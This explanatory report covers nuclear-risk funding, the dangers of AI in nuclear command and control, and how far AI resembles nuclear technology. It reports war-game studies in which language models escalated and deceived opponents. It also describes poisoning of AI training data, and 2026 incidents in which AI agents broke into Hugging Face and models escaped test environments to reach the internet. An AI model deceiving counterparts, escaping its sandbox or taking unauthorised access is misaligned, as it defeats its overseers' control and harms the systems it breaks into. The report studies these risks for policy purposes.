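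Campaigners' influence on a particular decision is easier to study, provided that somebody knows what officials wanted before the campaigners arrived. In November 2025 the Chinese government published an arms control document that mentioned preventing unauthorised or accidental launches. NTI, which had held its second failsafe workshop in Beijing the month before, presents this as a reflection of its progress. But Chinese officials have their own reasons to fear accidents, and they may have settled the wording long before the workshop. NTI's claim that it persuaded the US government to conduct a failsafe review is stronger, because the review did take place between 2022 and 2024, though an outsider would still want to know who else in Washington was asking for one.

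### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. From the late 1950s, a group of American scientists and strategists had argued that if one side built defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them, and that a country that felt protected might be more willing to strike first.

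The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the spread of this idea in a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*. He called the people behind it an "epistemic community", meaning a network of experts who share technical beliefs and policy aims. In his account, they developed the doctrine in universities and think tanks, and some took it into government under President Kennedy. They also presented it to Soviet scientists at Pugwash and other meetings, well before the two governments negotiated over it.

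Adler's argument is persuasive because Soviet policy changed so much. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed limits on missile defence at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea. Five years later, his government signed a treaty based on it. But Soviet leaders also had simpler reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and the United States looked likely to win a race to improve them. On the American side, the missile defence system had barely survived a Senate vote in 1969. The experts probably supplied the treaty's reasoning and vocabulary, but it is much harder to show that the two governments would not have agreed without them. Their success ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew from the treaty under a president who did not accept the doctrine.

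### Nunn-Lugar

The evidence is better for the Nunn-Lugar programme of 1991, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. In *Nunn-Lugar Report*, published by Open Philanthropy, Soskis (2013) asks how much credit for the programme belongs to the foundations that funded the research behind it.

In August 1991, hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Sam Nunn, then a senator, met Gorbachev in Moscow soon afterwards and came home worried about who would control the Soviet arsenal of some 27,000 nuclear weapons. He and Les Aspin, a member of the House, proposed using defence money for weapons security, humanitarian aid and the conversion of Soviet military industry. Many in Congress saw this as foreign aid, the White House gave little support, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan in mid-November.

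Six days later David Hamburg, the Carnegie Corporation's president, brought Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar together with Ashton Carter of Harvard. Carter's team had just finished *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how control over the weapons could break down, which Carnegie had helped to fund. After briefing the senators, Carter stayed to draft a bill with their aides, and two days later he repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. On 25 November the Senate passed the measure by 86 votes to 8. Several senators who had opposed the earlier plan supported it.

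Other things besides the briefing changed in those two weeks, though politics rarely offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. Lugar's support made the bill bipartisan. Soviet officials and analysts came to Washington to ask for help, and Sara Kutchesfahani, whose doctoral thesis Soskis draws on, credits them more than anyone with convincing the senators that the matter was urgent. Nunn had been worried before he saw the Harvard study, and his staff and Lugar's were already working on a similar scheme. Soskis concludes that a similar law might have passed without the foundations, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved in December.

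An article from the Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in California, goes further than Soskis and attributes the whole approach to Harvard and Stanford scholars funded by private donors, chiefly Carnegie. His narrower claim fits the evidence better, but it may still be too strong, since he relied heavily on participants' recollections and the foundations' own reports.

The Nunn-Lugar programme had large results. Soskis cites the dismantling or elimination of 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines by 2009. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, a hostile assessment, accepts that the firmest opponents of foreign aid saw the value of the original emergency effort. Unlike most disarmament proposals, the programme had the cooperation of the government whose weapons it would eliminate.

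The foundations could respond quickly in November 1991 because they had spent years paying for research and meetings with no particular bill in mind. Carnegie began its programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989. Two of the scholars they supported, Carter and William Perry of Stanford, later helped to run the Nunn-Lugar programme from inside the Pentagon. Longview's plan to have research ready for the next political opening follows the same logic. This case may make the approach look more effective than it is, because people remember the study a senator used but forget the many that nobody in power read.

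### ICAN and the TPNW

ICAN very probably helped to bring about the ban treaty, though that is a separate question from whether the treaty has changed any nuclear-armed state's behaviour. ICAN had campaigned for a ban for years before 122 states voted for the text in 2017, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize that year for its efforts. But Norway, Mexico and Austria had also hosted conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, and many governments were frustrated with the slow pace of disarmament under the NPT. It is unclear how far those governments would have gone without ICAN.

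ICAN's campaign shows little sign yet of affecting arsenals, since the number of usable warheads is still rising. Its supporters can fairly reply that stigma takes time to build, and that the nuclear-armed states planned much of the present expansion before the treaty existed. A better early test is whether the campaign can change the position of a government that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons for its defence. ICAN appeals to cities and parliaments partly for this reason, but no NATO member has joined the treaty. So far ICAN has had far more success organising states that had already given up nuclear weapons than persuading those that depend on them.

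### Is AI drawing resources away?

Nuclear policy and AI increasingly share people and money. Joan Rohlfing, NTI's president since 2010, left in June 2025 so that she and her son could start a company that aims to use AI to reduce nuclear risk. Matthew Gentzel, who helps manage Longview's nuclear fund, previously worked on policy research at OpenAI. FLI paid for a February 2026 roundtable where the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from the two fields.

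Nobel laureates were due to hold an assembly on AI and nuclear war from 14 to 16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome. In *From the Nuclear Age to the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, written the day before the assembly opened, Asagiri (2026) expected more than 200 participants, including around 30 laureates and representatives of prize-winning organisations, as well as former heads of government and AI researchers. The organisers planned to finish with a declaration on AI, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. Asagiri worried more that faulty AI advice would mislead leaders in a crisis than that a machine would launch a missile by itself. The declaration would not bind any government, so its influence would depend on whether officials or campaigners took it up.

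Some people in the nuclear field worry that AI will take the money and talented people that nuclear policy needs, and organisations that work on several risks provide some evidence for this. The Founders Pledge fund made ten grants in 2025. Seven, worth about $990,000, mainly concerned AI or its overlap with biology, and the other three, worth about $690,000, concerned nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute lists nuclear weapons as a risk in their own right when it describes itself in its podcast notes, but its *Policy and Research* puts AI governance first and treats nuclear risk mainly as something that AI could make worse.

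AI did not cause the field's long decline, however. Two-thirds of the foundations in international security had left by 1994, and the reason Persbo and Seyle give for MacArthur's exit has nothing to do with AI. The older groups have not shifted much towards AI. NTI spent only 4 percent of its 2025 budget on its programme for AI and emerging technology. In the consortium's first round, no project title mentions AI, while three concern weapons or conflict in space. Interest in catastrophic risks, including AI, has also brought the nuclear field new donors such as Longview and Founders Pledge. Without them, MacArthur's departure would have hurt the field more.

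Some of the apparent competition between AI and nuclear work also comes from how grants are labelled. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to add advanced AI to the curriculum of the Arms Control Negotiation Academy, on the grounds that most arms control experts know little about how fast AI is progressing. The grant is for AI, but it trains people who may later negotiate over missiles. Nuclear subjects with no obvious link to AI are the most likely to lose out. These include stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which were central to MacArthur's programme.

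## What are the dangers of AI in nuclear command, and what limits have been agreed?

A nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system consists of the people, sensors, computers and communication links that warn a government of an attack and carry its orders to its nuclear forces. Computers have helped to run these systems for decades, and hardly anyone proposes letting a machine decide by itself to launch. It is harder to settle how much AI should do before and after a human makes that decision.

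### From sensor to launch order

In the United States, the process starts with infrared satellites, which detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. Radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Officers judge whether the signals amount to an attack and, if they think so, connect the president to a conference with military commanders. The president has a binder, the Black Book, of reference material on the available options. If the president orders a launch, officers confirm that the order is genuine and send it as an Emergency Action Message, by landline or radio, to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and the other steps use up much of that time, so the president may have only a few minutes to decide.

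Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable listed eight functions that AI could take on in this system. The table combines their views on risk with those of Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote a background paper for the roundtable.

| Function | What AI might do | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate explosions and the ageing of warheads | Lower |
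| Diagnostics and maintenance | Predict faults in equipment | Low |
| Force management | Run logistics, update software and cryptographic keys | Low |
| Planning | Sort satellite images, draft and check attack plans | Fairly low |
| Situation monitoring | Combine data from satellites, radars and intelligence | Disputed |
| Decision-making | Find information for the president or recommend a course of action | Rises as AI moves from information to advice |
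| Communications | Find new routes for messages when links fail | Fairly low |
| Force direction | Reassign missiles to targets during an attack or, at the extreme, launch them | High to extreme |

The US agency that analyses satellite images already uses machine learning to sort them, and much American targeting relies on those images. Long thinks this may prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when US planners targeted the wrong building.

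He finds it much harder to draw a line in presidential decision-making. Showing the Black Book on a tablet would change little, but the tablet could then link to other databases, predict what the president wants to know, and finally recommend a course of action with its pros and cons. Each step seems reasonable after the one before, but the last would give the president an AI adviser that nobody has tested in a real nuclear crisis.

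The Soviet Union came closer to removing humans from the launch decision. Once switched on, its Perimetr system would enable a launch without further action by the leadership if certain conditions were met. According to Long, the government chose this system because it feared losing its leaders in a first strike but did not trust its officers with advance permission to retaliate. A present-day ruler with no trusted successor might find AI attractive for the same reason.

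### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are rare. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that a country's sensors register 10,000 harmless events a year that could be mistaken for missiles, such as rocket tests, fires and sunlight on clouds, and that a real attack happens on average once in 1,000 years. Suppose also that an AI detector catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless events.

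In an average year, the detector will raise 10 false alarms (10,000 × 0.001) and 0.00099 true ones (0.001 × 0.99). The chance that a given alarm is real is

0.00099 ÷ (10 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000.

If a second sensor, equally accurate and completely independent, had to confirm every alarm, both would give the same false alarm only about once a century (10,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year). Even so, only about 9 percent of confirmed alarms would be real.

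If the chance of an attack in a particular week rises to 1 percent during a crisis, a confirmed alarm from the same equipment that week is about 98 percent likely to be real. How leaders should read an alarm therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand, which the sensors cannot measure. Long suggests that AI could help by adding intelligence on the rival's readiness and patrols. That would be valuable if the intelligence were right, but if the system mistook a military exercise for preparations to attack, it would make a false alarm more convincing.

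In September 1983, a partly automated Soviet satellite system called Oko reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged the alarm false, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for SIPRI by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), uses the incident to illustrate the danger of relying on immature systems.

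Long is less worried, and expects the added risk of an AI false alarm to be modest because existing warning systems are already highly automated and can also err. The disagreement is partly because detecting missiles and advising leaders are different tasks. Sensors have recorded a great many missile launches, so AI has plenty of data from which to learn to recognise one. Nuclear crises are so rare that, as Su and colleagues point out, they provide very little data for training a system to advise leaders. AI may therefore become good at identifying missiles well before anyone can trust it to judge whether a war has begun.

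Governments also fear the opposite error, that a system will miss a stealthy attack. Making the detector more sensitive reduces that danger but causes more false alarms. Adding more AI systems may not solve the problem, because systems trained on the same data can make the same mistake. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, therefore recommends backup algorithms trained on different data. It also recommends a separate source of information that officers can use to check an AI system's warning.

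### Deference, haste and corrupted data

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, can stop people from catching the machine's mistakes. The problem may get worse as systems improve, because an officer who has never seen a system fail has little reason to doubt it when it does. Leaders may also defer to AI without using it themselves. The FLI framework notes that the officials who brief a leader would use AI to gather their material quickly, so trusted advisers could pass its errors on to the leader. The Arms Control Association worries that a commander under pressure who receives a list of options from an algorithm may never consider a diplomatic or unconventional response that is missing from the list.

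AI could lengthen or shorten the time for decisions. If software analyses a warning in one minute instead of five, the president gains four minutes to think, as long as that time isn't used for something else. But military organisations often want speed so that they can act before an opponent does. The FLI framework argues that if both sides optimise for speed, neither gains an advantage, and both may have to delegate more decisions to machines. One panellist at the Washington roundtable defended delay because slow human channels leave time for diplomacy and second thoughts. NTI also finds it hard to justify fighting a nuclear war at machine speed, since the main purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter one.

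India and Pakistan have even less time. During their conflict in May 2025, India fired supersonic BrahMos missiles at Pakistani bases, including one near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the government had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues report that the missiles had AI-based guidance, though their source is a Pakistani think tank. The missiles' speed and the short distance are enough to explain the lack of time without AI. But having so little time gives Pakistan a strong incentive to automate its response.

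Changing launch policy can also give leaders more time. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to give up plans that call for prompt retaliation. A president who doesn't intend to launch before enemy warheads land has less reason to act on an unconfirmed alarm from any computer. Such a policy requires confidence that enough weapons and commanders would survive an attack to retaliate.

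Su and colleagues describe how a cyber operation might also corrupt an AI system's training data so that it later misreads a particular signal. Such tampering is hard to detect because even the developers of modern AI often can't explain how it reached a conclusion. The FLI framework adds that attackers could trick people in the chain of command into giving them access. A faulty warning during a cyberattack would be especially dangerous because leaders might take the cyberattack as the start of a war.

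AI could also reduce some of these risks by searching for security flaws, monitoring the health of the command system during a crisis and rerouting messages when links fail. Rautenbach (2022) writes in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that machine learning could correct human error and bias when a crisis makes them most dangerous, but also warns that its limitations could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". The roundtable's participants did not settle whether AI would make the nuclear world safer overall, and preferred to judge each use separately. The Federation afterwards drew up policy options that include new tests and approval before a tool built for maintenance or analysis is used for decision-making.

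### Finding hidden weapons

Even when AI isn't part of a nuclear command system, it can make nuclear war more likely by helping countries find each other's nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on a country's ability to strike back after an attack, and many countries protect that ability by hiding weapons on submarines or moving them on trucks. AI can search satellite images, radar data and underwater sensor readings for these weapons far faster than people can.

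If a government believes that a rival can find most of its nuclear weapons, it can build more, spread them out, or prepare to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive. Chaudhry and Klein warned that in a crisis it may use its weapons for fear of losing them. Su and colleagues cite Chinese researchers at Tsinghua University who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared for their mobile launchers. They also cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that raises similar concerns about US submarines and recommends mobile land-based missiles as a supplement.

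Neither document shows that anyone can yet find all of a country's hidden nuclear weapons. The laboratory's report attributes the threat to quantum computing and better sensors as well as AI, and the FLI framework says the breakthrough might come more from such technologies than from AI. An attacker would need to find nearly all the weapons at nearly the same moment, because even a few surviving weapons could destroy cities. But a government could expand its forces or put them on higher alert without proof that they are vulnerable. A promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions does not address this danger, since humans would decide whether to expand, disperse or fire the weapons.

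### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the best-known studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in 2024. Eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 kinds of action, from peaceful talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions safely. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes when the game began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most violent.

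In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

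At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none surrendered or made a concession. They also deceived each other, signalling one intention and acting on another. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a known deadline. This matters because a warning of incoming missiles also sets a deadline.

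These games are weak evidence about what would happen in a real command system. The models played heads of state, a role no government has proposed giving them, and chose from lists of options that researchers had written. A model may treat the exercise as fiction and continue the story dramatically. Twenty-one games is also a very small sample, and different scenarios or instructions could change the results. A military would presumably adapt and test a model before using it, and the model's advice would go to people who could reject it.

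High rates of escalation also mean little without a human comparison, since people take risks in war games that they might avoid in life. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional US–China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed on many choices but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models also behaved much the same whether they were told they were simulating pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, which is worrying for anyone hoping to use a model to predict how a particular foreign leader will react.

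The studies are most useful as a warning about AI advisers. A system that consistently underrates concessions could skew the options a leader sees, even if it has no role in ordering a launch. To measure that effect, researchers would need to test officials with and without AI advice, under realistic time pressure. Participants in the Federation's roundtable recommended this kind of testing, which evaluates the humans and the AI as a team.

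### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement was notable because their governments have almost no nuclear arms control with each other. It was also an easy promise, since neither leader would want a machine to take the decision away from him. The statement imposed no legal duty, did not define human control and provided no way to check compliance. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a broader dialogue on AI.

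Other nuclear-armed states have made similar statements. Britain, France and the United States submitted a paper on responsible nuclear practices to the NPT Review Conference in 2022. At a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, all three and Pakistan endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, which includes human control over nuclear decisions. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. Russia's position is less clear. Su and colleagues cite only Western studies that find a consensus among Russian experts, but the FLI framework counts Russia among the governments that have made such a statement.

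In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on how they would ensure this, and to inform other governments voluntarily. Like most General Assembly resolutions, the resolution is not legally binding.

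The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed it, and China abstained. The United Nations record lists Russia, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and the United States and Britain also voted against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, still credits the resolution with giving governments a place to discuss the subject, which is a fair but modest claim.

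Some of the governments that voted against the resolution had already endorsed human control, so their votes do not show that they want machines to launch missiles. They may have objected to the broader wording or to outside scrutiny of their command systems. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that when the United States voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, its delegation warned of a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier.

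The companion resolution led to the first UN meeting devoted to military AI, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) described the meeting as an informal exchange. The General Assembly had also put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for its next session, which opened in September. In that session's disarmament committee, the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Supporters of regulation are now looking to another summit on military AI, in Nairobi in April 2027.

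In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This policy has no penalty or required test. Senator Edward Markey and others introduced a stricter bill in 2023 that would have barred federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law in that Congress. The Federation's policy options include reporting requirements and further language in defence bills on the most sensitive uses of AI.

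### Why human control is hard to define and check

Most of these promises would forbid an AI system from launching a missile by itself, but they do much less to restrict one that has shaped everything the president knows. Specialists distinguish a human "in the loop", who must act before a system can proceed, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can stop it. Governments have not agreed on what either term requires in practice. A president who has three minutes, one source of information and a single recommended option is formally in the loop but may have very little control.

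The wording of each promise therefore matters. Biden and Xi referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain have promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which seems to include assessing a warning. The General Assembly's demand covers entire command systems. A government could let AI judge whether an attack was under way, then write and rank the options, and still keep the Biden–Xi promise. This would be harder to reconcile with the French and British promise, though the government could dispute which actions are critical.

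Checking compliance would be difficult even with an agreed definition. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell what software does from the outside, and engineers can change it after the inspectors leave. Governments also have reason to keep their command systems secret, since a rival who knew how a warning system worked might learn how to fool it. The FLI framework acknowledges that transparency between the nuclear powers may be utopian for now. Even full access to the code would not show how often officers overrule the system.

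The framework grew out of meetings of experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States between 2022 and 2024. It proposes measures that depend less on access to secrets. The five governments would issue a joint declaration on human control, add AI terms to the nuclear glossary they already share, audit their own systems, and promise not to corrupt each other's data or launch cyberattacks on nuclear command. They would also set up an urgent contact channel for use if an AI system malfunctioned. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues rated a joint framework for AI in nuclear command, combined with a moratorium on high-risk uses, among the more effective of the six general policies, though superforecasters expected much less from it.

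The framework's most concrete technical proposal is an "air gap", a physical separation between the computers that carry launch orders and those that provide warnings and advice. A government's own auditors could confirm that the two are not connected more easily than they could interpret an AI model. An air gap would make it much harder for a faulty warning system to trigger a launch directly, but it would not stop an officer from passing the same faulty warning to the president.

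## How far is AI like nuclear technology?

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from the nuclear model even when they have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both cited the IAEA as an example, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff, according to a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* that the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian. But copying a nuclear institution makes sense only if AI shares the features that made the institution work.

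AI and nuclear technology both grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and are the subject of competition between great powers. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that both carry a risk of catastrophe and of miscalculation. These similarities explain why people want to control AI, but they don't help much in deciding how. Biology shares most of them, yet the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors.

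The differences are more useful for choosing policies.

| Property | Nuclear technology | AI | Policy affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inputs | Bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can make | Training needs advanced chips, which few companies make, but better software reduces the number needed | Control of supplies, which is likely to work for a shorter time |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone with access to the weights can copy them | Nonproliferation, because nobody can recall a published model |
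| Who develops it | Governments control the weapons | Mostly private companies | Treaties, because governments must control companies before they can promise restraint |
| Civilian use | Fairly narrow, mainly electricity and medicine | Almost every industry | Bans, which would also stop useful work |
| Speed of change | Weapon designs last for decades | New models appear within months | Fixed technical limits, which soon go out of date |
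| Agreement about the danger | Wide agreement on what a bomb does | Experts and governments disagree | Binding limits, which rivals accept more readily if they fear the same outcome |
| Visible disaster | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | No mass deaths, but AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026 | Public support for costly oversight |

### Materials, copies and companies

Critics of the comparison disagree about whether the two technologies' physical inputs are alike. Klyman and Piliero consider them the one important similarity, because a country needs chips to train an advanced model just as it needs fissile material to build a bomb. Horowitz and Kahn reply that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that its owners can keep from everyone else. They point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. For now, US firms control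 roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent, according to a separate article in Foreign Affairs.

Much of this dispute is about how long a control has to last. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up. Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb despite nuclear controls, so chip smuggling alone does not show that chip controls are pointless. But the need for uranium or plutonium held some countries back for decades, and the need for chips seems unlikely to do the same.

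Copying is a bigger problem. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons spread quickly despite secrecy, yet only nine countries have them. A bomb design is useless without fissile material. Model weights are more like the finished bomb than the design, because a thief who copies them gets the result of all the computing used to train the model. Klyman and Piliero note that models one generation behind the best are free to download, and that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. A nonproliferation policy for AI would therefore have to protect the weights as well as the chips, and could do very little about models that developers had already published.

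Private companies do most AI development. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Companies also built much of the Manhattan Project, but under contract to a government that owned the result. AI companies have their own customers and reasons to sell widely. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. They seem right at least that domestic governance should come first, because a government can't credibly promise a rival that its companies will hold back if it has no legal power to stop them.

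### Where to draw the line

Horowitz and Kahn observe that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, so strict nuclear controls affect a small part of the economy. AI is useful almost everywhere, and the same model can be used for both good and harm. For example, Klyman and Piliero describe a system that helps chemists design drugs but could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

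Nuclear technology divides less cleanly into peaceful and military uses than they suggest. France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations, although they describe the reprocessing of plutonium as having no peaceful purpose. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. But inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is. Most reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. Nobody has found a comparable number that separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one.

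Horowitz and Kahn argue that the two technologies also confer power differently. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, so nonproliferation has the clear aim of stopping more countries from getting one. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, like that of engines or electricity, and no single model marks the point at which a country "has" it. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, similarly expects AI with human-level abilities to spread like earlier technologies that do not work by physical force. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception and give its creator a lasting lead, but they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven". Many people who want nuclear-style controls worry most about superintelligence, so the two sides are partly arguing about different systems.

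The pace of change in AI makes any fixed limit harder to maintain. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and that definition still made sense when the treaty ended in 2019. A limit on the compute used to train a model could be out of date within a few years as software becomes more efficient. This is one reason Klyman and Piliero prefer to restrict behaviour. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet ships should act near each other, whatever equipment they carried. Klyman and Piliero also cite a 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although US officials later accused China of breaking it.

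Horowitz and Kahn would instead start from bodies that already set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Such bodies are a better model for regulating products that governments want people to use safely than for a system so dangerous that nobody should build it yet.

### AI without a Hiroshima

The bombings of August 1945 showed the world what an atomic bomb does to a city. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that AI has had no such moment to turn fear into political action, and that waiting for one would be too dangerous. AI's harm also might not arrive in a single moment. *Today’s AI Threat*, from the Stanford security centre CISAC, likens AI more to nuclear winter than to nuclear war, and warns that equating it with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms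 race dangerous.

The major developers had several serious incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The *Foreign Affairs* essay mentions reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta of models that left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to the essay, these incidents probably won't create lasting political pressure, because they have done no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives.

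The breaches weaken one sceptical argument, since unauthorised attacks by AI agents are no longer hypothetical. But they killed nobody, and the public learned of them mainly from reports, so the Cuban missile crisis, a near miss, is a closer nuclear comparison than Hiroshima. That crisis shows that modest agreements do not require a catastrophe. Within a year of it, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But a catastrophe is not enough to secure ambitious agreements. Hiroshima led to a plan for international control in 1946, but the plan failed, and the NPT came a quarter of a century later.

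Near misses may still do less to prompt agreements between governments on AI than on nuclear weapons. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced the prospect of war themselves, whereas the 2026 breaches began in companies' tests. Washington and Beijing might have agreed to their AI dialogue even without the breaches.

### The nuclear record as a model

The *Foreign Affairs* essay also objects that the comparison overstates how well nuclear governance has worked. John F. Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 states could have the bomb within a decade. Far fewer have it even now, but the essay credits much of that to causes other than treaties and inspectors. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive, while Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were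 determined enough to build it anyway. Luck mattered too, since a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships during the Cuban crisis.

If American pressure did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, a new agency for AI would need a government willing to apply similar pressure, including to its own companies. But the essay may underrate the inspectors, because pressure is easier to apply, and to justify to allies, when someone can establish what a government is building.

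### Hatz's defence of the comparison

Hatz (2025), of the Alva Myrdal Centre, argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear technology overlook many of the comparison's uses. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that mentioned AI together with terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA", then screened their titles, abstracts and introductions and followed up reference lists. She kept 43 works that focused on AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case, excluding any that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing agreements or law to particular uses such as AI weapons.

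A researcher who studied nuclear history and found no lessons for AI would be unlikely to write a paper that met these criteria. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use the comparison, but much weaker evidence of how often it helps.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- **Early development and governance.** The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind.
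- **International security and strategy.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one state from seeking dominance through superintelligence.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Much of this work considers the IAEA or arms control treaties as models for AI.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** These works look mainly at nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Some recommend that developers prove their risks are below a set threshold, or that AI law borrow from the rules on who pays for a reactor accident.

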